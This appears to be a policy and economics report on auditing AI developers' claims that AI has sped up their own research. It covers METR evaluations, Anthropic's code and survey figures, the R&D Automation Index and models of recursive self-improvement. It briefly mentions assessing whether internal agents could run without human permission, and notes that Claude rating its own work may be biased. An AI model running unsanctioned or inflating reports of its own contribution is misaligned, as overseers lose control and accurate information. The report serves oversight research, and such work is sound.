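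METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on the assumed wage of $150 an hour. If researchers at a frontier company cost several times that, the same agents would be competitive up to larger budgets. The contest also has a fixed goal, and that kind of work suits agents best. The method could be applied to a developer's real projects, but only with the company's own figures for pay, computing and time.

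### Which developers have let outsiders test this risk

One complaint about OpenAI is that it named outside evaluators for biological risk, cyber risk and sandbagging in its GPT-5.5 system card, but none for self-improvement. If so, the card was an exception in OpenAI's record. METR assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for research-automation risk in 2025, and it gave an explicit verdict on the Critical threshold for GPT-5.6 Sol.

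GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released publicly after finding that it met the High threshold for self-improvement, according to a system card passage that Zvi quotes. OpenAI made this determination itself. Outsiders have less reason to doubt a company that says its model has crossed a threshold than one that says its model has not, though a company does gain something from calling its product powerful. In the same passage, OpenAI reports that the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not reach High, and this finding arguably needs an independent check more.

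Other developers have also given outsiders access, though not always to study this question. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. It also received non-public information about how the companies used those models. The assessment was mainly about whether AI agents inside a company could start running without human knowledge or permission. But all four companies can evidently give an outsider access to unreleased models when they choose to, so testing research ability before release would not require a new kind of arrangement. Anthropic has gone further on research automation by having METR review the evidence in its risk reports.

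There are far fewer outside testers than developers. METR has been involved in nearly every independent verdict on this risk. It accepts no payment for the work, but its *Featured Research* notes that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens (free use of their models). Its capacity is also limited. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's public tracker of its measurements, warns that results may come some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some releases.

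## Checking how much a developer's research has actually sped up

Testing a model cannot show how much its developer has used it or gained from using it. To check a usage trigger, an outsider needs records of how people did the research, and the developer holds nearly all of them. METR's inspection of Anthropic gives some idea of what records exist. A list relayed by thezvi includes counts of code and code changes, surveys in which teams estimated how much AI had helped them, spending on AI agents over time, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members.

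Most of these records describe how much work AI does or how much staff produce. Research speeds up only if the extra output relieves whatever was holding research back. So a developer could truthfully report large increases on nearly every internal measure without building better models any sooner.

### Code written by AI and code merged per engineer

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before the Claude Code tool launched in February 2025. Anthropic gets this figure by attributing merged lines to Claude where it can, and warns that its attribution has gaps. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, a figure that also counts scripts and experimental code. Both figures can be true, so a company can look more or less automated just by choosing which code to count. The broader count may be more relevant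 to research, since much experimental code probably never gets merged.

The percentage of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much code is written in total. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those lines, its share is 80%, and she saves the time she would have spent writing them, minus the time she spends checking them. Claude's share is also 80% if she still writes her 100 lines and it adds 400 lines of rarely used tests, but then she saves no time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code.

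Code merged per engineer avoids part of this problem by counting the total. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, it gives the multiple as an average compared with 2021–2025, which is a different claim. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose in 2025, so including 2025 in the baseline should lower the multiple, and a few heavy users of agents can pull an average well above what is typical. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. It also says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding, but an AI model can write long-winded code even when no one has a motive to pad it.

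Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a large "researcher uplift", the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has grown. He finds that, if each line is as good and concise as code written before 2025, every standard economic model he tried gives an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

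The inference depends on how code combines with the rest of the job. Suppose a researcher used to spend a share c of her time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, she could spend all of her time on the other work, so her output, and the code that goes with it, could grow by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − c)

If she used to spend half her time coding, the limit is 2. For an eightfold increase, she would have to have spent at least seven-eighths of her time coding, which seems too high for most researchers. So staff probably now write more code for each idea. That could be valuable, for instance if they run experiments they used to skip. But the records of merged code would look the same if, as a reader of Kwa's note objected, a team tested many more ideas in code and found good ones about as often as before.

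### What staff believe about their own speed

Asking researchers directly avoids the problem of valuing code, because they can take quality into account. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition is meant to exclude work that people took on only because AI had made it easy. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it finds the overall claim plausible.

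Redwood Research was less convinced. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the number, if true, should radically change forecasts of when AI will transform research. It calls for more credible measurements of uplift inside companies, which it describes as hard but doable.

The estimates kept rising. In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. This was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons: people answered with little effort, and an individual's gain is different from a gain for the whole company. A researcher who finishes an analysis in an hour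 instead of a day may honestly report a large speedup, even if she then waits a week for a training run. The average is also hard to compare with the median from the March poll, because a few answers of "50 times" can raise an average a lot.

The wording of the question also matters. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May said that AI tools had made them three times as fast at the median, but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR had expected speed to give the higher number. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour can correctly say they made it six times as fast, but they might never have made the chart without AI. A developer that asks about speed will therefore tend to report a larger effect than one that asks about value, even if both report honestly.

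Respondents' answers were broadly consistent with each other. On questions with the same wording, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a person who overestimates AI's help on one question will probably overestimate it on the next. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers. METR (2026) also objected to a 16-person survey on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because calibrated responses are difficult to get.

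### Believed speed and measured speed

The main reason to distrust these estimates is an experiment that METR ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), tasks took about 20% longer with AI. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, so they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

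The measured slowdown is less relevant now, because the tools have improved enormously and the participants were working on open-source projects, not training frontier models. Their mistaken belief that the tools had sped them up matters more today, because it shows that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong on work they know well. We can't infer from it how far to discount a researcher who reports a fourfold gain in 2026, and the error may have shrunk as the gains became more obvious.

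METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The raw results pointed to a speedup of 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, both with wide margins of error. Becker and colleagues consider these data unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part when it meant doing some of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

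Developers also held back tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR (2026) therefore thinks the new estimate is probably a lower bound. The selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the most active AI users, who resemble an AI company's staff more than the others do.

The same difficulty would be greater in a trial inside Anthropic or OpenAI, since it would ask people to give up a tool that does much of their daily work. A less disruptive alternative is to give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest. But this would measure only the new model's advantage over the previous one, while a usage trigger like Anthropic's depends on the whole contribution of AI. A few weeks is also too short to see whether the teams with the new model produced better research, rather than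 just finished their tasks sooner.

### Logs of what the agents did

AI agents leave detailed records of their work, which could be used to estimate how much time they save. METR (2026) tried this on a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have taken to do each task without AI, and from that estimated how much time the staff had saved.

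The result probably overstates the benefit. The transcripts leave out everything people did without AI. People also mostly do tasks they specialise in, so without AI they would have been faster than the generic engineer assumed in the judge's estimates. METR had checked those estimates against only 34 known completion times. However, the analysis also ignored other coding agents, chat interfaces and help with work other than coding, which would make the result too low.

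Even a perfect estimate of how long the work would have taken a person could overstate the time saved. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A log analysis would count this as four years saved. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so it didn't free up four years of anyone's time for research. The company did gain a more reliable system, but that was probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

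Logs can also show how often agents succeed. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether the agent in each session clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Part of the rise could come from staff learning which problems to hand over, and Anthropic says changes in workload can cause short-term swings. Some sessions may also lack corrections because nobody checked the work closely.

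A developer could also log what its researchers spend on agents and what share of tasks of a given length the agents complete. Spending is less informative because it is only an input. If researchers stop worrying about waste, or start ten attempts where they used to start one, spending rises whether or not they get more done. Completion rates measure finished work, but they depend on which tasks are in the sample. If researchers give better agents harder problems, the rate could stay flat while the agents become much more useful. Neither figure measures the difference between what researchers achieved with the agents and what they would have achieved without them.

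### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's most ambitious measurement is a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to show how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Anthropic published it on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on how the company oversees its agents and allocates computing power.

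The scale comes from Epoch AI. Economists who study automation usually rely on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI considered those tasks far too broad for tracking AI research, so it drew up its own list from the research literature and interviews with AI researchers. According to Envisioning, the list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Each task gets an automation level from 0 to 5.

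| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI is not involved |
| AL1–AL2 | AI gives more limited help than at AL3 |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5, "autonomous" | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

To apply the scale, Anthropic had Claude rate work using internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research was at the "leads" level, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work had reached AL5, where Claude would have to find a problem, work out a solution, and develop, test and deploy it by itself.

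The rise is large enough that the way Anthropic works must have changed substantially. But several things other than faster research could affect its size.

Small improvements in the model can produce a large jump in the index, because AL4 has a threshold. If a lot of work was just below "leads" in February, a slightly better model could move much of it above the threshold by August. The index could also stay flat for months while Claude became far more useful within a level.

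The mix of work can change too. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If cheap agents let the company take on many small jobs that it used to skip, and Claude leads those jobs, Claude's share of the work rises even if people do everything else as before. How much the index would rise depends on how tasks are weighted. Weighting them by how often they appear in the records, how many hours they would take a person, or how much they matter to the next model could give very different percentages.

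Work records also cover some kinds of work better than others. Agents and their users leave extensive written records, while a senior researcher may decide to abandon a project in a conversation that nobody writes down. Models are weakest at decisions of this kind, so leaving these decisions out would make research look more automated than it is.

Finally, Claude was judging its own contribution, which could bias the ratings in its favour, though it doesn't have to. Anthropic has checked for this kind of bias elsewhere. In its study of moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion in up to 64% of cases. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. So the judge does not simply favour Claude, at least on that task. To check the index for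 this bias, people could rate a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. Comparing February with August also requires the same version of Claude, with the same instructions, to rate both months, since a newer model may apply "leads" more generously.

The index does not measure speed, even if every rating is right. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but the published index is compatible with very different speedups, including none. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work would take people without AI. If Claude's 26% now took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. If people also did the 64% at the "collaborates" level in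 half the time, they would be about 2.4 times as fast. If supervising and correcting Claude took as long as doing the work, they would be no faster than before.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that other developers could reproduce the index, with third parties validating it. The method does seem reproducible, since Epoch AI's scale is public and any company with work records and a capable model could apply it. But reproducing Anthropic's own figure requires Anthropic's records. Two companies could also use the same method and get results that aren't comparable, if one records more of its work or uses a model that rates more leniently.

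Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor metrics such as the index, which would raise the check on the index from claim only to inspected evidence. METR found that the models serve mainly as assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. This is consistent with a company in which Claude leads about a quarter of the work and completes none of it alone, but it does not test the ratings.

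### What an auditor would need

For each kind of record, an honest developer can make choices that change the figure a lot. An auditor who wants to reproduce the figure needs to know which ones the developer made and have enough of the raw data to try others.

| Record | Honest choices that raise it | Honest choices that lower it | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Count scripts and throwaway code | Count only merged code that the company can trace to AI | The code history, the attribution rules, and a sample to check by hand |
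| Code merged per engineer | Use an average; start from a low year | Use a median; include a year when AI already helped | Code per person per day, headcounts by role, later deletions and rewrites |
| Staff estimates | Ask about speed; poll heavy users | Ask about value; poll everyone | The exact questions, who received them, who answered, and permission to ask again |
| Automation ratings | Weight by number of tasks; rate well-documented work | Weight by importance; include unrecorded decisions | The sampled records, the weights, the rater's instructions, and human ratings of the same sample |
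| Agent logs | Credit all work at the time it would take a person | Credit only work that people would have done anyway | Full transcripts, including abandoned sessions, and timed human attempts at some tasks |
| Controlled trials | Choose tasks that suit AI | Let enthusiasts and their best tasks drop out | The random assignment, a list of refusals and withdrawn tasks, and timing data |

Reconstructing these figures takes time as well as access. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also depended on two Anthropic researchers who collected data and met with it often. Without that help, an auditor would probably have struggled to find the right records, let alone interpret them.

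A developer's summary of its speedup estimate can matter as much as the figure. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell from it how close that guess was to two. Letting an auditor publish a number and a range, even with the underlying data withheld, would prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

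### From more work to faster progress

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that the fraction of work done by AI is a fairly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. This is perhaps too harsh, since AI could not have sped up a company where it did none of the work. But the commenter identifies a problem that better data would not solve. Every productivity figure compares a company with an imagined version of itself without AI, which would have chosen different projects, hired different people and written less code.

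Another obstacle is that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole process can go. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a rule about the speed of computers. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as engineers merged more code, and staff came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. The extra code, ideas and tools would all raise the internal measures of output, even though some of them were waiting in a queue.

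For these reasons, METR relied mainly on benchmark scores for its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and treated the interviews and surveys as consistent with it. The internal records were more useful for working out the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but could not explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The reasoning behind this estimate is largely redacted, so the public can't tell how far it rests on firm data rather than judgement.

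OpenAI has published a broadly similar position. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that the most common metrics concern how far AI augments or replaces researchers, and argues for instead tracking how well each new model predicts text, which OpenAI has measured in much the same way for years. This measures the product of the research, so nobody has to put a value on anyone's working time. But it cannot show whether AI, extra computing power or a good human idea caused the improvement, so the internal records would still be needed.

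### What the records catch that tests miss

Usage evidence has a great advantage over tests because it comes from the work the trigger is about. In a test, a model gets a well-defined task, the right files and a way to check whether it has finished. At a company, the model may lack context that nobody has written down, and its output has to pass review, wait for processors and fit with everyone else's changes. No outside test of Claude's coding ability could have revealed the review bottleneck at Anthropic, for example. If anything, a better score would have led an outsider to expect a larger speedup just as human review was starting to limit it.

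The frictions can also be smaller than outsiders assume. People learn to split projects into parts that agents can handle, and they catch many of the mistakes that would count as failures in a test. So a model that could not finish a research project alone might still save its users weeks of work.

The METR inspection suggests that this makes a practical difference. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the report led many others to expect faster progress too. METR had tested Claude models from outside for years, but it changed its view because it saw the results of unreleased models and how Anthropic's researchers were using them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.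 He also said that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

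## From a test score or productivity figure to a rate of progress

Anthropic and OpenAI state their usage triggers as multiples of a pace of progress, but test scores and productivity records don't measure that pace. A 16-hour time horizon is a measure of what a model can do, while the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March is about their own productivity. Comparing either figure with a doubling of the pace of progress requires knowing how much research work AI speeds up, how much faster algorithms improve when researchers get more done, how much of overall progress comes from computing power, and how fast progress would have been without AI. Outsiders have only rough estimates of these four numbers. Developers have better data but don't know all four either.

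### What doubling the rate means

In a footnote to the April version of its policy, Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, the compute (computing power) used to train a model triples in a year. Algorithmic efficiency also triples, so a developer needs only a third as much compute to reach a given level of capability. Together these gains are equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times the previous year's compute. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means a gain of about 81x in one year, rather than the 18x that comes from doubling 9.

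If AI speeds up research but doesn't make chips arrive any sooner, compute still triples, and algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27. Because these gains multiply, the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the gain, and log 27 is three times log 3. So for the overall rate of progress to double, algorithmic progress has to run at three times its usual rate, fitting three years of improvement into one.

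The threefold requirement comes from an example in which algorithms and compute contribute equally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of both growth rates. Estimates for algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5x to 10x a year. The lowest covers only the main phase of training in small models, where the figure for the largest models is 2.5x, and the highest covers the whole process of building a model. Training compute has grown by 4x to 5x a year since 2010. If algorithms improve 10x a year and compute triples, algorithms already account for most of the progress, and they need to improve only about 2.5 times as fast as usual. If algorithms improve 3x and compute grows 4.5x, they need to improve about 3.4 times as fast.

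The two sources also may not be separable. Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly and usually infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Gundlach and others show that past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones, a finding Cunningham and colleagues consider convincing. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until the developer had enough compute to exploit them, so AI could make algorithms 27 times better on paper without doubling the rate of progress.

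### From research output to overall progress

The following model is illustrative. Suppose AI multiplies researchers' output by L, and this multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by L^a. The exponent a measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to more research output. If a is 1, doubling output doubles the algorithmic rate, and if a is below 1, something else, such as a shortage of processors for experiments, absorbs part of the gain. Compute keeps growing as before and supplies half of baseline progress. The overall rate, as a multiple of baseline, is then

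(1 + L^a) / 2

With L = 4, the rate of progress is 1.5 times the baseline if a is 0.5, and 2.5 times if a is 1. It reaches twice the baseline when 4^a = 3, at an a of about 0.79. The same staff answer can therefore fall above or below Anthropic's threshold depending on the value of a, which outsiders don't have.

| Research output, L | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
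| 4 times | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 12 times | 1.55 | 2.23 | 3.35 | 6.50 |
| Output needed to double progress | 39 times | 9 times | 4.8 times | 3 times |

In this model, doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress, even when a is 1, because half of progress comes from compute, which stays the same. If a is 0.3, even the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn would leave the company well short of doubling its progress.

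The value of a at which a fourfold gain in output doubles the overall rate of progress also depends on the split between algorithms and compute. It is about 0.65 if algorithms improve 10x a year and compute 3x, and about 0.88 if algorithms improve 3x and compute 4.5x. So an outsider who knew that a was 0.75 would still need to know how fast the developer's algorithms and compute were improving beforehand to tell from the staff poll whether the overall rate had doubled.

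### From automated tasks to research output

Staff polls at least try to measure L. A test result is one step further back, because it only shows how well a model does certain tasks. Amdahl's law connects the two. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, total output rises by

L = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of a research team's work ten times as fast, including the time people spend checking it. That work now takes 8% of the original total time and the remaining 20% is unchanged, so the team finishes in 28% of the time and L is about 3.6. If a better model does the same 80% a hundred times as fast, L rises only to 4.8. If the model stays at ten times but handles 90% of the work, L rises to 5.3. In this example, a modest increase in the range of tasks AI can do raises L more than a tenfold increase in speed.

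This is a problem for outside testing, since most tests are better at measuring s than p. A benchmark can show that a model optimises training code much faster than a person does, but an evaluator needs the developer's records to know what share of research time goes into that task. L also becomes very sensitive to the share of automated work as that share approaches 100%. With very fast AI, automating 90% of the work gives an L of 10, and automating 95% gives 20. Even an evaluator who estimated the share to within five percentage points could be wrong about L by a factor of two.

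Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the time horizons of spring 2026 would let researchers automate less than half of their work, which should mean less than a twofold speedup. But he makes an exception for researchers who can switch to projects that benefit from huge amounts of basic engineering. A team gains more than the law predicts if it can replace one clever experiment with a hundred simple ones, and less if human review becomes a bottleneck, as it did at Anthropic.

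### How far computing power holds research back

The exponent a is below 1 largely because researchers need processors as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If AI lets researchers design four times as many experiments but the company has the same number of processors, researchers must wait or run smaller experiments.

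Published views on how much this matters differ widely. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated that a fourfold gain in staff productivity meant less than a doubling of progress, and that doubling progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. In the illustrative model, that implies an a of about 0.3. Todd thinks that a 1.6-fold increase in researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress about 1.2 times, which implies an a of about 0.7. These values are only rough translations, because neither Anthropic nor Todd necessarily splits progress evenly between compute and algorithms, as the model does. With Todd's implied value, progress would double if staff became a bit less than five times as productive, compared with about 40 times for Anthropic's.

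Cunningham and colleagues describe an indirect way to estimate the number *a*. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how strongly total research effort responds to it, because otherwise the company could do better by shifting money between inputs. One study they cite puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models, so 1% more output from researchers would add about a third of 1% to research effort. If research effort converts one for one into the rate of algorithmic progress, *a* is about a third and output has to rise 27-fold. This fits Anthropic's estimate fairly well, but the method is only reliable for small changes. Over a fourfold gain, the response could weaken a lot if researchers can do little without more processors.

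The most direct attempt to measure how easily labour can substitute for experimental compute came from Whitfill and Wu, who also co-wrote the joint paper. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, and the joint paper calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that developers could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress, which would be expensive. More cheaply, developers could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that twice the researchers would bring 1.4 times the algorithmic progress, a would be about 0.5. Their answers would still be opinions, but managers probably know more about what is holding up their own teams than an outsider can infer from wages and chip prices.

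### The baseline and the cause

Even a perfectly measured rate of progress has to be compared with the rate expected without AI. Suppose a developer's effective scaleup last year was 36x. If it would have been 9x without AI, progress was about 1.6 times as fast as that baseline. If it would have been 6x, progress was twice as fast, since 6 × 6 = 36. The two baselines might differ only in whether human researchers alone would have tripled or doubled algorithmic efficiency. Someone who thinks good ideas are getting harder to find will choose the lower baseline and conclude that AI has sped up progress more.

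Anthropic sets this baseline for its own trigger. It has the best information for the task, but it also has a stake in the result. The trigger's other comparison, with Anthropic's own past progress, leaves less room for judgement, but the company still has to decide which generations of models were developed with significant help from AI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing how much AI automation speeds up capability growth inside a company. A shared method like this would at least make it easier to see whether a developer and an auditor disagree about the data or about the baseline.

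More compute can produce the same capability gains as faster research. In Anthropic's example, a company could reach 81x by growing compute 27x while algorithms improved at their usual 3x. Its models would improve at double the usual rate without any contribution from AI. More staff can have a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In the illustrative model, a company that suddenly quadrupled its researchers would see the same acceleration as one whose AI made each researcher four times as productive. An auditor needs the company's headcount and compute records to tell these cases apart.

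Some growth in compute is hard to assign to either side. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI raised the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents 100-fold in six months. If research sped up as a result, AI did the extra work, but it used processors that the company could have used for experiments. An auditor could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain, or only with the part beyond what the same processors would have achieved otherwise.

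The choice of comparison also affects how to read METR's autumn findings at Anthropic, which were that the pace of progress doubled in a year and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, they mean that without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as the year before. The actual rate was then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7 times the rate without AI, which is short of a doubling. But AI was probably already helping a year earlier, in which case the rate without any AI was lower and the multiple higher. To tell whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, one would have to know how much it was already helping a year earlier.

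### What public scores can show

Anyone can track progress with public test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, so models can be compared even after some of the tests have become too easy. Cunningham and colleagues find that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Anthropic's example treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, so its 9x a year would add about 14 points a year, and 81x would add about 29. An outsider therefore knows roughly what a doubling of the rate of progress should look like on a chart.

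Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was well above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic estimated how much the trend had steepened by fitting a line with a bend in it. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, more than four times as fast. Both estimates use the same scores, so whether growth had at least doubled depended on where Anthropic put the bend.

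The estimated rate also depends on the dates used. Todd reads Anthropic's index as showing about six months of progress in two months, which is three times the normal pace. But he notes that counting to a full release would make the interval three months, assuming that took another month. The pace would then be only twice the normal one. Neither date shows when the model was ready, and a company can bring a release forward or delay it for commercial or safety reasons.

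Outsiders who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale concluded that Mythos Preview was roughly on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that the two versions differ because Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's gives more weight to mathematics. A reader of his post objected that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that the second only converted it to place Mythos Preview alongside models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the two charts were not independent evidence. The disagreement was partly about whether to compare Anthropic with its own past or with the whole industry. A company that has been behind can beat its own trend just by catching up.

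Todd considers four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute, producing early gains that it could not repeat at the same pace. Models might have begun to learn general skills that carry over to much longer tasks. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress tripled. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests that it is about five times as large. He also doesn't think the productivity gains from Opus 4.6 were big enough to explain the jump.

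Anthropic also denied that AI was the cause. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advance was sensitive. Outsiders could therefore see from public scores that something unusual had happened, but only the company and its reviewers could examine the interviews behind the explanation.

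Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was back on the old trend, which fits the idea that Mythos was a single oversized model. In July, however, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that this was slightly above the larger Claude Fable 5, and that Opus 5 was the first model in its line on the steeper Mythos trend. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, so a very large training run is a less plausible explanation for its score. But a developer can use a large model to help train a smaller one, so some of the gain may still come from the earlier investment in the larger one. A few more releases would show whether the steeper trend continues, but not how much of it is due to AI.

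Prices and sales are even more indirect evidence. Todd reports that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Much of this growth came from Anthropic, which grew faster than OpenAI but could slow once it has no more market share to take. The cost of renting processors, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months. Better algorithms would have this effect if they made each processor more valuable, but so would ordinary demand for popular products. These figures are useful because developers can't easily manipulate them, but they are very weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up research.

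### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A company could double its pace without reaching this point, for instance if AI gave research a large boost that then stopped growing. But the question is relevant to Anthropic's trigger, because applying it involves judging whether the trend could lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

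In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which adds to research effort, which in turn produces better algorithms. Each step in this loop has a strength, defined as the percentage rise in its output for each 1% rise in its input. If the three strengths multiply to more than 1, progress sustains its own acceleration. If they multiply to less than 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller one, and the acceleration fades unless the company adds more people or chips.

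The paper puts the strength of the last step, from research effort to better algorithms, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly 3x a year. For the step from algorithms to capability, it uses the 6.5 points on Epoch's index. The remaining step, from capability to research productivity, then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

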